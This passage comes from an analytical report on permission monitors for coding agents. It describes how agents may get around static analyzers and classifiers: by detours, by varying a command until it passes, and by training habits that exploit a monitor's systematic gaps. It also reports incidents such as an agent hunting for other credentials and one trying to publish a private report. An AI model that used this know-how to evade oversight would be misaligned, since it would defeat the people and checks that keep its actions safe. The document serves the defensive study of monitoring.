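Many users allow opaque actions without any of these limits. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. 5% had rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which are practically equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

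A user who adds a rule allowing `python` decides once, before any of the scripts exist. The rule doesn't limit what a script can reach, store anything that would help undo its effects, or check those effects as they happen. It treats a script that adds two numbers the same as one that deletes a database. Such rules are understandably popular when users approve almost every prompt anyway, but they remove the prompt for the actions an analyzer can determine least about.

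Auto mode therefore ignores rules that allow arbitrary code to run, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would bypass the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete. The user's settings don't change, so the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

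It isn't always clear which rules are narrow. OpenAI recommends precise rules for Codex and gives the example of `pnpm run lint`, which uses the package manager pnpm to run a project's style checks. Anthropic's auto mode sets aside rules for package managers' run commands. What `pnpm run lint` does depends on a definition in the project's own files, which an agent working on the project may be able to change. This would matter little inside a sandbox, which would still limit what the changed command could do. But Codex's rules determine which commands may run outside the sandbox.

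## How agents may learn to exploit an analyzer's gaps

A backup script does the same thing whether or not an analyzer has examined it. If the analyzer doesn't model a rare shell feature, ordinary scripts still use it just as rarely, and mostly for harmless purposes. This is one reason deliberately unsound analyzers can be useful to programmers.

After a monitor refuses an action, an agent may try something else. If its developers train it on tasks where a monitor decides which actions run, the training favours actions that the monitor allows. Either way, a gap in the analyzer that hardly matters for ordinary scripts can become important, even if the agent does not know the gap exists.

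This could happen in three ways, and the published evidence for them is uneven:

| | What happens | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest detour | Something blocks the usual approach, and the agent finds another that happens to pass | Experiments and incident reports show that agents often take detours |
| Search within a session | The agent varies an action until the monitor allows it | Related incidents, and tests in which researchers told an agent to defeat the monitor |
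| Habit from training | Training rewards outcomes that depend on the monitor, so the agent increasingly does what passes | Experiments with monitors that read a model's output, reasoning or internal activity, but not with static analyzers |

### Honest detours

In the experiments by Davidovich and colleagues, some agents retried a blocked action, some tried another approach, and some gave up. The operating system enforced the same restrictions on every program an agent started, so a different approach could waste money but couldn't reach anything forbidden. A monitor that relies on predictions provides this protection only where the predictions are sound. Where they aren't, the agent's second approach may be harmful in a way the analyzer doesn't cover.

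Anthropic describes a detour of this kind from its internal use of Claude. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied this and asked the user how to proceed. The upload had failed for ordinary technical reasons, so Claude was not trying to get around a monitor. If the monitor had not covered the fallback, the report would have become public without anyone trying to exploit a gap.

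### Searching for an action that passes

An agent may also keep trying variations of the same action. Trębacz and colleagues explain that this is a risk because developers optimize the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Anthropic reports an incident in which an agent got an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

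OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer, but Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often these attempts occur. The successful attacks on the first version of Tether came from an agent instructed to defeat the monitor. They show that an agent can do this when told to, but they don't show how often agents do it unprompted.

When an agent searches for a command that the monitor will allow, the result depends on the analyzer. Suppose the Shell Judge can't determine which file a command will write to, and the agent rewrites the command until the file name is clear. If the analysis is sound and its assumptions hold, the version that passes stays within the policy, so the search has produced a better command. If the monitor instead allows any command in which a bug finder reports no problem, the version that passes may be as harmful as the first, but written in a form the bug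 finder doesn't model.

### Habits that training can reinforce

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt tasks and makes the behavior that earned high rewards more likely. A model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers can add a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects reward hacking, but the model may then learn to avoid detection instead of doing the task.

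In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests that graded its solutions. They compared two realistic monitors: a language model that judged the output, and a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Most runs with either monitor still ended in reward hacking.

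The researchers then simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing some of them at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed reward hacking at least as well as realistic monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn, whereas a realistic monitor tends to repeat its mistakes.

The rewards in the experiment show why this matters. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the standard penalty was also 3 points. Against a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, overwriting the tests earned on average

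3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points.

An honest attempt solved the problem about 35% of the time, and the monitor wrongly penalized 10% of such attempts, so it earned about

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

Honesty therefore earned more reward. Suppose another monitor is also 90% accurate on average, but always misses one variant of the hack. That variant earns the full 3.5 points, so a model that finds it has a strong incentive to keep using it.

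A static analyzer's mistakes are highly systematic. If it lacks a rule for some harmful behaviour, it misses that behaviour every time. In the runs with a probe, the model first exploited errors that the probe already made before training. Its internal activity changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores only later. By analogy, if developers trained an agent against an analyzer, the analyzer's existing gaps would be the first concern. An analyzer whose mistakes are all false alarms would be much safer in this respect, because it would miss no harmful action that the agent could learn to use.

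Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem. In runs where one judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs. However, more capable judges lost less accuracy when the researchers used them in training, even though all the judges had performed similarly beforehand.

Weak penalties did not stop reward hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed it more often, but the monitor then dominated the reward, which encouraged the model to learn evasion. In 40% of runs with the strongest penalties, the model ended up giving almost only incorrect answers. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalizing them prevented the changes in internal activity that misled the probe, but it didn't stop the model from exploiting the probe's original errors. Discarding made no difference with the judges.

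Adaptation isn't inevitable, however. Wong and colleagues applied their findings to a medical chat task where the reward favoured agreeing with patients even when the patients were wrong. With a more sensitive monitor, easier problems and, for the judge, a more capable model, reward hacking fell to the level seen in training without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, an improved judge suppressed the hacking completely, while an improved probe had only a small effect.

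The study used one small model and monitors that lowered a reward after the fact. A monitor that blocks actions could affect training similarly without an explicit penalty. If it blocks an action the agent needs, the task may fail and earn no reward, while an action that passes may lead to success. Training would then reinforce the actions that pass, even if nobody intended to train the agent against the monitor.

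*RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties in training, recommends penalizing only specific actions that a program can verify, such as executing a destructive command. It also recommends rewarding the compliant alternative, and warns that the penalty must not become the main learning signal. This agrees with what Wong and colleagues found about strong penalties. But a checker can verify only the destructive commands it recognizes, which is the original problem with opaque actions.

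Training may also teach an agent to behave differently when it believes it is unmonitored. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studies this risk with three simulated jobs, including one as a sales agent. In each, a file shows whether the session is monitored, and complying with the written policy always earns the highest reward. Training uses only monitored sessions, so an agent could learn either to follow the policy always or to follow it only when the file shows that the session is monitored. Both would earn the same reward in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common.

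### Training pressure on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, examines what happens when training puts pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analyzed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, and looked at how often the model took shortcuts to its reward and how often its reasoning mentioned them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

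| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, judged by the terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched only for the relevant terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour became more common. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the decline.

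The result concerns a monitor of reasoning, so it applies to action analyzers only by analogy. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but it can't run a shell command without sending it to the shell. To get a harmful effect past an action analyzer, the agent needs a command whose real effects differ from those the analyzer predicts, and a sound analysis rules this out as long as its assumptions hold. The analogy is much closer for an analyzer that looks for suspicious words in a command.

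### Why a measured miss rate is not an upper limit

Harmful actions take many forms, and a monitor may detect some forms much better than others. Let xᵢ be the share of harmful actions that have form i, and mᵢ the share of those that the monitor misses. The overall miss rate is

M = Σ xᵢmᵢ.

The monitor determines mᵢ, its miss rate for each form of harmful action, but the agent determines xᵢ, how often it uses each form. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 harmful actions in a log have form A, of which the monitor misses 1%, and the other 10 have form B, which it always misses. It misses about 20 actions in total, or 2%. If the agent later uses form B for half of its harmful actions, the miss rate rises to 50.5% even though the monitor hasn't changed. If it uses only form B, the miss rate is 100%.

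The only limit that holds for every mix is the highest of the mᵢ, and ordinary traffic is a poor way to find it. Anthropic's test of real overeager actions had 52 cases. A random sample of that size has about a 59% chance of containing no example of a form that makes up 1% of harmful actions. The error estimates from Chow's rule have the same weakness, because they assume a fixed mix of inputs.

Trębacz and colleagues note that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous cases, so they also evaluate Auto-review on synthetic ones. On the synthetic cases, it missed a much larger share of overeager actions than of planted instructions. On the hard version of another benchmark, MonitoringBench, it did not deny any action in 3.9% of the harmful runs. Each of these results depends partly on the cases in the test, so none of them is a general miss rate for Auto-review.

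The same caution applies to Apollo Research's synthetic attacks on auto mode, where the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. But the miss rate would exceed 7% if an agent adapted to the strengthened classifier, because the agent would make more use of the kinds of action that the classifier still missed.

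A test with no misses can have the same limitation. Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, tried to hijack three Claude models with instructions planted in the material they read. None of its 720 attempts against each model succeeded in auto mode. However, the evaluators had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how often attacks adapted to the newer models would succeed. It also provides little evidence about the classifier, because even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

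### What to tell an agent after a refusal

An agent that knows why the monitor refused an action can correct the action more easily, but may also learn what the monitor fails to detect. The makers of coding agents disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic tell the agent why an action was refused and instruct it not to work around the refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. Anthropic considers false alarms tolerable because the agent can continue after them. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 harmless actions has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. If every refusal ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Anthropic expects an agent that is told the reason to need only one retry after a false alarm.

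LM Studio prefers not to tell Bionic's agent about rejected commands, because the agent might try a more dangerous workaround. It lets the user decide what to do with most of them. The developers don't even want the agent to know that anyone is reviewing its commands for safety.

None of the three companies reports an experiment comparing the two approaches. OpenAI's recovery figure is encouraging, but by itself it doesn't show how many of the recoveries were safe. If the agent finds a harmful alternative and the reviewer misses it, the session still looks like a recovery. Only an independent check of the alternatives would distinguish safe recoveries from harmful ones. LM Studio gives a plausible reason for silence but no measurements of how often a refused agent does something worse.

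Silence also can't prevent every risky workaround. The agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested received only ordinary error messages, and they still spent a lot of effort on workarounds. Claude tried to publish the internal report after an upload failed, not after a refusal. Bionic avoids some of these workarounds by making the agent wait for the user.

The content of the reason probably matters as well. An agent that reads "This would publish a private report" learns which effect to avoid. An agent that reads "The analyzer can't determine the file name" learns about a limit of the analyzer, but it needs this information to write the command more plainly. If the analyzer withholds approval from everything it can't judge, such a message reveals where false alarms occur but much less about where harmful actions would pass.

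### Limits on repeated refusals

If the agent learns why an action was denied, the operator also needs to set a point at which the agent stops trying. Codex counts denials within a turn, which is the agent's work in response to one user message.

| Product | Limit | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, with Auto-review | 3 denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews | Codex interrupts the turn |
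| Claude Code, in auto mode | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session | The user approves actions manually; without a user interface, the process ends |
| Bionic | No number given | The user decides on each rejected command, unless it is too destructive to run |

A simple calculation shows what such limits achieve. Suppose the agent tries to do something harmful, each attempt has the same chance m of passing, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

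1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

| Miss rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 52% | 77% |
| 17% | 43% | 84% | 98% |

Even a monitor that misses only 7% of attempts is therefore weak protection against an agent that can keep trying. Stopping the agent after three refusals in a row helps a lot, though it may still succeed before reaching that limit. Real attempts, however, aren't independent. A static analyzer gives the same verdict on an unchanged command in an unchanged environment, so repeating a refused command achieves nothing, but an agent that learns from each refusal could do better than the table suggests.

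The limits can also stop honest agents. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent reaches 20 refusals after an average of 5,000 harmless actions. False alarms often have a common cause, so an agent can get three in a row, which would almost never happen if they were independent. For example, if the analyzer has no rule for a company's installer, it may reject every command that starts the installer, and an agent that tries three versions of the command in a row would reach the limit without doing anything wrong.

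Codex lets the user correct such a mistake without adding a standing rule that would also allow other actions later. According to OpenAI, the user can select a denied action and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that action, and the reviewer still checks the retry, taking the approval into account.

None of these limits would detect a habit learned in training, because an agent that has already learned which actions pass may never receive a refusal for the monitor to count.
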